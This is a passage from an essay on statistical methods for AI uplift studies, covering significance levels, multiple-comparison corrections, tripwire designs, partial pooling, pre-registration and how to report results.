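In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) recommend this kind of calculation in every field that uses significance tests. Researchers would choose the smallest effect that matters, then find the alpha that minimizes the average of the two error rates, or a weighted average if one error is more serious. The paper advises weighting the errors equally unless there is a strong reason not to. Even with equal weights, the alpha in the example is 0.19, almost four times the usual 0.05.

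*Justify Your Alpha: A Primer on Two Practical Approaches* (Maier and Lakens, 2022) proposes setting alpha either to minimize the combined rate of misses and false alarms or to balance the two rates. In the example, both methods give the same alpha if the two errors are equally harmful. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, minimizing gives an alpha of 0.66, while balancing the expected harm from each error gives about 0.46.

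Maier and Lakens also warn that 0.05 can be too loose when a study is very large. With 500 people per arm, a one-sided p-value of 0.04 corresponds to an observed uplift of only 0.11 standard deviations. A result that small is much more probable if there is no uplift than if the true uplift is 0.5 standard deviations. If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the best alpha for such a study is about 0.00004. The usual 0.05 is too strict for most uplift studies because they are small, but it would be too loose for a study large enough to make both errors rare.

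### When a study is too weak to guide the decision

An alpha of 0.66 shows that something is wrong. At that level, the researchers would declare uplift even if people with the model scored up to 0.12 standard deviations worse than people without it. That declaration would raise the probability of a real uplift only from 50% to 60%.

The expected costs explain why the calculation gives such a high value. The table counts the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a miss as 10, and again assumes a 50% chance of medium uplift:

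| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Releases the model without a study | 5.00 |
| Tests 25 people per arm at 0.001 | 4.54 |
| Tests 25 people per arm at 0.05 | 2.28 |
| Restricts the model without a study | 0.50 |
| Tests 25 people per arm at 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Tests 100 people per arm at 0.13 (the best alpha for that size) | 0.10 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a small study at the usual 0.05 level is worse than no study, because it would clear a dangerous model 45% of the time. The developer would do better to restrict the model without testing it. Choosing the best alpha makes the small study only slightly better than no study. Quadrupling the number of participants reduces the expected loss much further. With about 150 people per arm, the best alpha is back at 0.05, even with misses weighted this heavily.

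Mudge and colleagues found a similar problem in a published study of tadpoles. The study compared eight lakes that had never had fish with three from which fish had been removed, and found no significant difference (p = 0.14). If the smallest difference that mattered was one standard deviation, a test at the usual alpha would miss it 74% of the time. Raising alpha to 0.27 cut that to 37% and made the observed difference significant. If a difference of half a standard deviation mattered, even the best alpha gave an average error rate of 44%, little better than tossing a coin. Mudge and colleagues concluded that no choice of alpha could make the design suitable for detecting a difference that small.

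They also ask whether industries that use natural resources should be encouraged to run environmental impact studies with so little power that only extreme damage would be statistically significant. If such a study gives a false positive, the company loses an economic opportunity, while a miss leaves everyone else with a damaged environment. Under a fixed alpha, a company that wants a non-significant result can take a small sample.

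Choosing alpha by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm would remove much of that advantage. If a miss is ten times as bad, a developer with a harmless model faces a 66% chance of a false alarm with 25 people per arm, 13% with 100 and 5% with 150, which gives the developer a reason to recruit more people.

### What drug regulators do about side effects

Drug regulators have long looked for harm in trials that companies designed mainly to show a benefit. The FDA's 1998 statistical guidance is the American edition of ICH E9, a guideline shared by regulators in several regions. In it, the FDA accepts that corrections for multiple tests are appropriate when researchers use hypothesis tests on safety outcomes, "but the Type II error is usually of more concern". For these outcomes, it prefers descriptive statistics and confidence intervals in most trials. It also allows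 researchers to use p-values to flag differences that deserve more attention among many safety measures.

The European Medicines Agency, then called EMEA, was blunter. Its *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) called correcting such flags "counterproductive", the word Benda repeated in 2017. It added that a substantial difference in side effects would raise concern whatever its p-value, depending on how serious the side effects are.

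Neither document rules out correction. The FDA asks companies to report every sign of toxicity they find, but to consider the number of comparisons when they judge whether a sign is real. EMEA makes an exception for safety outcomes in a trial's confirmatory strategy, which is the set of planned tests meant to support a claim. Researchers should normally treat these outcomes like the main measures of benefit and apply the same corrections. A company may therefore use loose tests to search for danger, but it needs stronger evidence to put a safety claim on the label.

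Both texts are old, but the agency still uses them as its starting point. It lists ICH E9 with a later addendum clarifying how to define the effect a trial is meant to estimate. The European guidance on multiple testing has been under revision for years. According to Benda, the draft treated safety as outside the guideline's scope because regulators assessing safety want to show an absence of harm. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) still listed the revision as ongoing, with a workshop on the subject planned for 2026.

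The biostatistician Irwin Bross titled a 1985 article *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*. Researchers can prove a hazard by finding one substantial effect, but to prove safety they have to exclude every effect large enough to matter. In an uplift study with a one-sided test at 0.05, about 20 people per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a large uplift of 0.8 standard deviations. If the model gives no uplift, researchers need about 310 people per arm for the same chance of ruling out an uplift of 0.2 standard deviations.

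Uplift studies resemble the search for side effects. Both have many possible outcomes and too few participants to detect moderate harms reliably, and the sponsor usually hopes to find nothing. These similarities support flagging uplift without a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

However, side effects are usually a secondary matter in a drug trial, so regulators expect little conclusive evidence about them. Uplift is the main question of an uplift study, so researchers can name it as the primary outcome and choose a sample size to suit it. This makes low power a weaker excuse. If the result will decide whether the model is released, EMEA's rule for confirmatory safety outcomes is the closer precedent.

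To interpret a flag, regulators can also combine safety data from all of a company's trials, and EMEA expects researchers to judge the flag by what they already know about how the drug acts. An uplift team often has only one experiment on a new model and knows less about how the model might help people. Drug trials also record side effects in the people who take the drug, whereas uplift studies measure how well people perform a task that stands in for a harm to others. A false alarm in an uplift study may therefore be a real improvement on a task that matters little, and a stricter alpha would not prevent it.

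### Objections to a looser alpha

Nobody knows precisely how bad each error is or what the prior probabilities are. The harm from a miss depends on how likely someone is to misuse the model and how much damage they would do, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best alpha in the example would be 0.96, which would mean restricting almost every model. The prior probability matters just as much. If only one model in ten gives a medium uplift and the two errors are equally bad, the best alpha falls to about 0.017, stricter than the usual level. With the same prior, it rises to about 0.20 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

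The best alpha also depends on the size of uplift that matters. If a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, and real uplift is as likely as no uplift, the best alpha is 0.36 for a small uplift, 0.19 for a medium one and 0.08 for a large one. *The quest for an optimal alpha* (Miller and Ulrich, 2019) likewise found that the best level depends on many features of a research field, and that 0.05 is about right in some realistic cases.

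Researchers who keep alpha at 0.05 are still making these judgements, because every alpha is best for some combination of harms and probabilities and wrong for others. Rough figures are enough to choose one. In the example where both errors are equally bad and a real effect is as likely as not, any alpha between 0.10 and 0.30 gives an expected loss within about 10% of the minimum, while 0.001 gives about 2.4 times the minimum. People who disagree about whether a miss is as bad as a false alarm or twice as bad can still agree that 0.001 is too strict for a study of this size.

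A developer may be biased when it weighs misses against false alarms, because it loses sales if a false alarm delays a model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. Even an honest developer that counted only its own losses would choose a stricter alpha than the public would want. Rudner thought scientists should be precise about the value judgements in their work, and a developer could do this by publishing the ratio it used to weigh the two errors. Publishing the ratio doesn't make it fair, so it would be better for an outside body to set it.

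People may also learn to ignore alarms if many of them are false. Suppose a developer tests 100 models with 25 people per arm, and ten of the models give a medium uplift. With alpha at 0.05, the developer can expect about ten alarms, of which five or six are real. At 0.19, it can expect about 25 alarms, of which eight are real and 17 are false. If staff then act on only two-thirds of the alarms, they catch no more dangerous models than they would by acting on every alarm at 0.05. A looser alpha therefore helps only if the developer commits to a response that staff can't easily skip.

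When a false alarm leads a developer to hold back a harmless model, researchers, doctors and other users lose whatever it would have done for them. That loss is part of the harm of a false alarm, and it could justify a fairly strict alpha if the only possible response were to cancel the release. But a developer usually has milder options, such as releasing the model with stronger safeguards on the dangerous subject, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out serious uplift. If most users hardly notice the safeguards, a false alarm does less harm, so the best alpha is higher.

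The most practical worry about a flexible alpha is that people will adjust it after seeing the result. Suppose a developer gets a p-value of 0.04 and then announces that a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss. With 25 people per arm and equal odds, the best alpha is about 0.036, so the uplift is no longer significant. A critic could as easily argue that misses are worse and count a p-value of 0.25 as a finding of uplift.

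Mudge and colleagues leave some room for this because they describe setting alpha after the data are in, using the actual sample size and the observed spread of scores. They insist, however, that researchers choose the smallest effect that matters beforehand and never replace it with the effect they observed. An uplift team can be stricter by fixing the costs, the prior probability and the effect in standard deviations before the study begins. Alpha then depends only on how many people take part, so the team can publish a table of the alpha for each possible sample size in advance and avoid a new debate over alpha if participants drop out.

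### Tripwires and final verdicts

A developer can respond to an alarm by testing the model further or by blocking its release. If the alarm is false, these responses do very different amounts of harm, so they justify different significance levels. Unneeded testing wastes some money and a few weeks or months, while blocking the release may deprive users of the whole benefit of the model.

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) considers testing one hypothesis at several alpha levels instead of searching for a single best level. An uplift team could use a loose level to decide whether to run a second study and a stricter level for the final decision. European regulators similarly distinguish between results that flag a possible problem and results that confirm a claim.

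Suppose the tripwire is a study with 25 people per arm. If it goes off, the developer recruits 100 new people per arm and restricts the model only if the second study is significant at 0.05 in a one-sided test. The results depend heavily on the level of the tripwire:

| Level of the tripwire | Chance of a needless second study | Chance of restricting a model that gives no uplift | Chance of catching a medium uplift |
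|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.25% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 1% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 2.5% | 93% |

With a tripwire at 0.001, the procedure misses 91% of medium uplifts. The second study has 97% power, but the developer almost never runs it. Raising the tripwire to 0.20 increases the chance of catching a medium uplift to 80%, while a harmless model still has only a 1% chance of being restricted. The second study removes most of the first study's false alarms, so a looser tripwire leads to few unwarranted restrictions.

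OpenAI described its study of GPT-4 as an early trial of a tripwire, so the fairest standard for it is the significance levels that suit a tripwire. By that standard, an uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been strict enough. The gain OpenAI observed would have triggered a second study, but it wouldn't by itself have justified withholding GPT-4.

A stricter alpha is easier to defend in the larger second study, which decides the final verdict, because a false alarm does more harm at that stage and the study would still have enough power. But a non-significant result wouldn't show that the model is safe. If the confidence interval includes a dangerous uplift, the developer needs either more participants or stronger safeguards.

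Testing in two stages can also reduce the number of participants needed. With the tripwire at 0.20, the two-stage procedure needs 90 people on average for a model that gives no uplift and about 215 for one that gives a medium uplift. A single study with the same error rates would need about 160 in either case. The two-stage procedure therefore needs fewer people overall unless more than about half of the models tested give a medium uplift.

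## Estimates, pooled models and analysis plans in place of a corrected verdict

A tripwire followed by a final test gives only a yes-or-no answer, even with well-chosen significance levels. Several researchers want uplift studies to report more than that, and want the analysis to be chosen before anyone sees the data.

### Lenient corrections and a test of safety

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to correct leniently for multiple comparisons and to report both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also ask for enough participants to give 95% power, at a significance level of 0.05, to detect the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They want an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model is safe.

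Reporting both the raw and the corrected p-value takes no extra analysis. A Bonferroni-corrected p-value is the raw one multiplied by the number of tests, so a reader who has the raw value can redo the correction for any family of tests. If OpenAI had reported both, much of the argument over its footnote would have been unnecessary. But Vaccaro and colleagues don't define "lenient", and when the two p-values fall on either side of 0.05, each side can cite the one that supports its view. Researchers still have to say beforehand which one they will base their conclusion on.

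The proposed error rates also don't go as far as the argument for them. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm, but 95% power at an alpha of 0.05 limits both error rates to 5%, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

A bigger difficulty is their example of the smallest effect of concern, a fivefold gain. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task without the model. A fivefold gain would raise that to 50%. A one-sided z-test needs only about 26 people per arm to detect that gain with 95% power, which is almost exactly the size of OpenAI's groups. The same study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling, from 10% to 20%, and would need about 270 people per arm to detect it with 95% power.

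The example's fivefold figure is a bigger problem when used as a safety margin. Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift ratios that earlier studies reported, which range from 0.94 to 2.5. The highest is for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger safeguards. Under a fivefold margin, a large enough study that found the same ratio would have cleared that model. If ten people in a population could cause serious harm unaided, a model with a fourfold effect would add 30 more and still count as safe. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and their method works with any margin, but whoever uses it has to justify the margin they choose.

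The ratio is also unreliable when successes are rare. It is infinite if nobody in the control arm succeeds, even if only one person in the treatment arm does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but with arms of equal size, one success against none has a one-sided p-value of 0.5.

Developers should also replace their equivalence test with a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test usually consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above an upper limit and one to rule out effects below a lower limit. A non-inferiority test here uses only the upper one. Only the upper limit matters for safety, because developers don't need to show that a model doesn't make attackers worse at their task. With 25 people per arm and limits of half a standard deviation, a model that gives no uplift has about a 54% chance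 of passing the upper test alone, but only about a 10% chance of passing both.

### Describing what people do

Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop the hypothesis test. They cite the variability of people and outcomes, and argue that regulators and designers don't yet use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions that need one unambiguous answer. They would split a task into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next, and count the mistakes in each. Several observers would independently record how participants use the model, and these observations would carry the same weight as the quantitative results.

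Such records can show a developer where a safeguard would work, which a p-value can't. Variability between people is a weaker reason to give up testing, because random assignment and confidence intervals are designed to handle it. If people differ a lot, the interval will be wide, and readers should know that. Developers also use this evidence to make yes-or-no decisions, as Anthropic did when it chose the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

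Without a decision rule, it is also easier to pick the result that suits a preferred conclusion. At Los Alamos, the group with the model had three successes on the first attempt and the other group had one, but after the second attempt the totals were four and three. Counting only products confirmed by laboratory analysis, they were three and two. A critic could write that the model tripled the success rate, and a developer could write that it made almost no difference, without either of them misreporting the data.

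Instead of power calculations, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest setting the sample size by dividing 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the treatment group would need at least 100 people. They justify this size by saying they want to see uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case. A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

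### Partial pooling

A Bonferroni correction raises the standard of evidence for each estimate without changing the estimate itself. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) prefer to adjust the estimates using a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true effects come from a common distribution and estimates its average and spread from the data. Each noisy estimate then moves part of the way towards the common average, an adjustment called partial pooling.

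Suppose a team gives 250 people one of five tasks each, with 25 people per arm on every task. Graders use a 10-point scale, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed gains are 1.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0 and 0 points.

1. The average gain is 0.6 points.
2. Each gain has a standard error of 0.57 points, so chance alone would give the five gains a variance of 0.57² ≈ 0.32.
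3. Their actual variance is 0.48. Subtracting 0.32 leaves 0.16 as the estimate of how much the true effects vary between tasks.
4. Real differences therefore account for 0.16 ÷ 0.48, or one-third, of the variation. The model keeps one-third of each gain's distance from the average and removes the rest.

| Task | Observed gain | One-sided p-value | Gain after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.93 |
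| B | 1.0 | 0.042 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the AI model had no effect on any task, the gains would usually vary about as much as chance predicts, so Step 3 would leave little or no variation. All five estimates would then move close to an average near zero, and the team would have roughly one chance of a false alarm instead of five, without raising any threshold. If the tasks differed greatly, most of the variation would be real and the estimates would hardly move.

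Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for a college entrance test in eight schools. The largest estimated gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and a hierarchical model that pooled the schools' results reduced that estimate to 11. They then simulated 1,000 similar studies in which the true effects of coaching differed slightly between schools, and compared every pair of schools. Uncorrected ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and the hierarchical model did so in 5%. Significant differences were in the right direction 63% of the time with ordinary tests and 89% with the hierarchical model.

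Those simulations compared schools with one another, but an uplift study compares each task with zero, and in that comparison pooling can create false positives as well as remove them. In the example, tasks D and E showed no gain, but their pooled estimates are 0.40 because the model helped on other tasks.

Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, measured this problem in simulated trials of one cancer drug on five groups of 13 patients with different tumours. They calibrated a hierarchical model to give each group a 10% false-positive rate when the drug worked in none of them. The rate in groups where the drug didn't work rose to 16.9% when it worked in one group and to 42.1% when it worked in four. In an uplift study, this error would matter little if uplift on any task led the developer to restrict the whole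 model, but it would matter more if the developer added safeguards subject by subject.

Partial pooling can also hide a task on which the model is dangerous. Suppose there are ten tasks instead of five, and the observed gain is 2 points on one and zero on the rest. The same calculation shrinks the 2-point gain to 0.56. An ordinary one-sided test of that task gives a p-value of about 0.0005, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. Researchers who worry about help with one critical step should therefore report the unpooled estimates too. Daniells and colleagues also examined models that allow some probability that a group's effect is unrelated to the others. When the drug worked in four groups but not the fifth, one such model reduced the false-positive rate in the fifth from 42.1% to 16.1%, and their modified version reduced it to 11.2%.

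With few tasks, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption, made before seeing the data, about the spread of true effects. The five gains in the first example are compatible with a standard deviation between tasks of anything from zero to about 1.9 points. Fixing it at 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.63 points for task A, and fixing it at 1 gives 1.36. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) recommends special care with this prior when combining few studies, and favours priors that give little weight to very large differences. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) favours a prior that gives more weight to large differences, and finds that a common alternative, the inverse-gamma prior, can badly distort the results when only a few effects are real. An uplift team should choose its prior in advance and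 show how the results change under another.

The effects also have to be similar enough to share a distribution. Gelman and colleagues consider this reasonable for several measures of the same thing, but they wouldn't treat 120 combinations of outcomes, treatments and subgroups as interchangeable. OpenAI could more easily have pooled accuracy across its five tasks than pooled accuracy with speed and difficulty. Each participant attempted all five tasks, so a few unusually able people could have raised all five estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* dealt with this by including a term for each participant's skill in its pooled analysis.

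### Fixing the analysis in advance

All these methods require the analyst to make choices, including the margin, the prior and which p-value determines the conclusion. Pre-registration fixes these choices in a dated record before the data exist. For an uplift study, the record should state the primary outcome, the family of tests, the direction of the test and alpha. It should also give the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the decision each result would lead to.

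Pre-registration is as effective at preventing a selective search for a negative result as for a positive one. Suppose a model gives a medium uplift on both accuracy and completeness, the two scores correlate at 0.5, and each arm has 25 people. A one-sided test of either measure alone has 54% power, but a developer that looked at both and reported only the weaker one would report significant uplift only about 37% of the time.

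Active Site registered its laboratory trial before participants started, and registered a detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which arm. After the trial ended, but before the analysts learned the assignments, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original mark. The change would look suspicious if the team had already known them.

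However, a developer can honestly follow a bad plan. It could register a small study with a correction for 50 tests, follow the plan exactly, and still miss most real effects. Someone without a stake in the result therefore has to examine the plan while there is still time to change it.

### Who should choose

Vaccaro and colleagues would give this job to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. These bodies would run a confidential registry with controlled access, because a public plan might reveal dangerous details of the tasks. Independent reviewers would check each study's methods before data collection began. Vaccaro and colleagues also want developers to run their most important studies jointly with these bodies, and regulators to set levels of uplift that trigger a review.

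A registry would also make it harder to withhold results. If a model gives a medium uplift and a developer runs three studies with 54% power each, there is an 84% chance that at least one finds no significant effect. A developer that published only that study could report it accurately and still mislead readers. If all three plans were registered, the institute would know that two studies were missing.

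The weakness of a confidential registry is that the public has to trust the people who run it. An institute may depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and a government may want its country's companies to succeed. The institute could reduce this problem, without revealing what participants did, by publishing how many studies each developer had registered, when it registered them, and whether each final analysis followed the plan.

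Moving a study outside the company doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. OpenAI supplied the models for the Los Alamos study and gave technical help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave Active Site money and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Active Site says it consulted funders on parts of the design but that they had no authority over it. Outside researchers may also be biased, for example toward alarming findings if those attract funding. An analysis plan that both the developer and an independent reviewer have accepted in advance protects against bias in either direction.

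### What practitioners say

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues conducted interviews in the summer of 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Corrections and significance levels hardly feature in their account. They left statistical validity out of their framework because the problems practitioners reported concerned what to measure, what caused the results and how far those results applied elsewhere. Models changed during studies, control participants could get help from AI, and a task might represent only one of many routes to the same harm.

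This doesn't show that the studies' statistics are sound. The interviewers asked people to focus on challenges specific to AI, and low power and multiple testing are problems in every field. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two equal arms, a study of that size has about 83% power to detect a medium effect in a single one-sided test, but only about 27% power to detect a small one. Only one interviewee came from an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers choose their tests.

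When the interviewees discussed analysis, they favoured estimates and disclosure. One recommended estimating the size of an effect instead of relying only on a test of its direction, and wanted researchers to register, before seeing the results, what they thought various outcomes would mean in the real world. Another complained that developers' reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week. A third said that contracts can protect the right to publish, though Paskov and colleagues note that this depends on the researchers' bargaining power. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policymakers should look for agreement among several studies with different designs, since no single study can establish that a system is safe.

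### What full disclosure looks like

The invented study of 250 people can show how a team might report its results. Suppose it also measured completeness and speed. With an average and five separate tasks for each of the three measures, it has 18 possible tests. The team could publish these p-values for accuracy, to be compared with 0.05:

| Analysis | Average over the five tasks | Task A |
|---|---|---|
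| One-sided, uncorrected | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Two-sided, uncorrected | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| One-sided, Bonferroni for 6 accuracy tests | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| One-sided, Bonferroni for all 18 tests | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Two-sided, Bonferroni for all 18 tests | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The paragraph beside the table could read:

> Before recruitment, the team registered average accuracy over the five tasks as the primary outcome, with a one-sided test at 0.05 and no correction. An independent reviewer approved the plan, and the team followed it. People with the model scored 0.60 points higher on average than people without it (4.5 against 3.9 out of 10; 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.10; p = 0.009). This uplift is significant under the plan and would also be significant in a two-sided test, but not after a Bonferroni correction for six or more tests. The team had set 1 point as the smallest gain that would matter.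 The study does not rule out a gain that large (p = 0.058 in the non-inferiority test), so the team cannot call the model safe. The largest gain was 1.6 points, on task A (95% interval 0.5 to 2.7). Partial pooling reduces it to 0.93, or to between 0.63 and 1.36 under the other priors the team tried. Under the registered rule, stronger safeguards are needed if the primary test is significant or if the study cannot rule out a gain of 1 point, and both conditions hold. Other researchers can access the scores, but not the content of the tasks.
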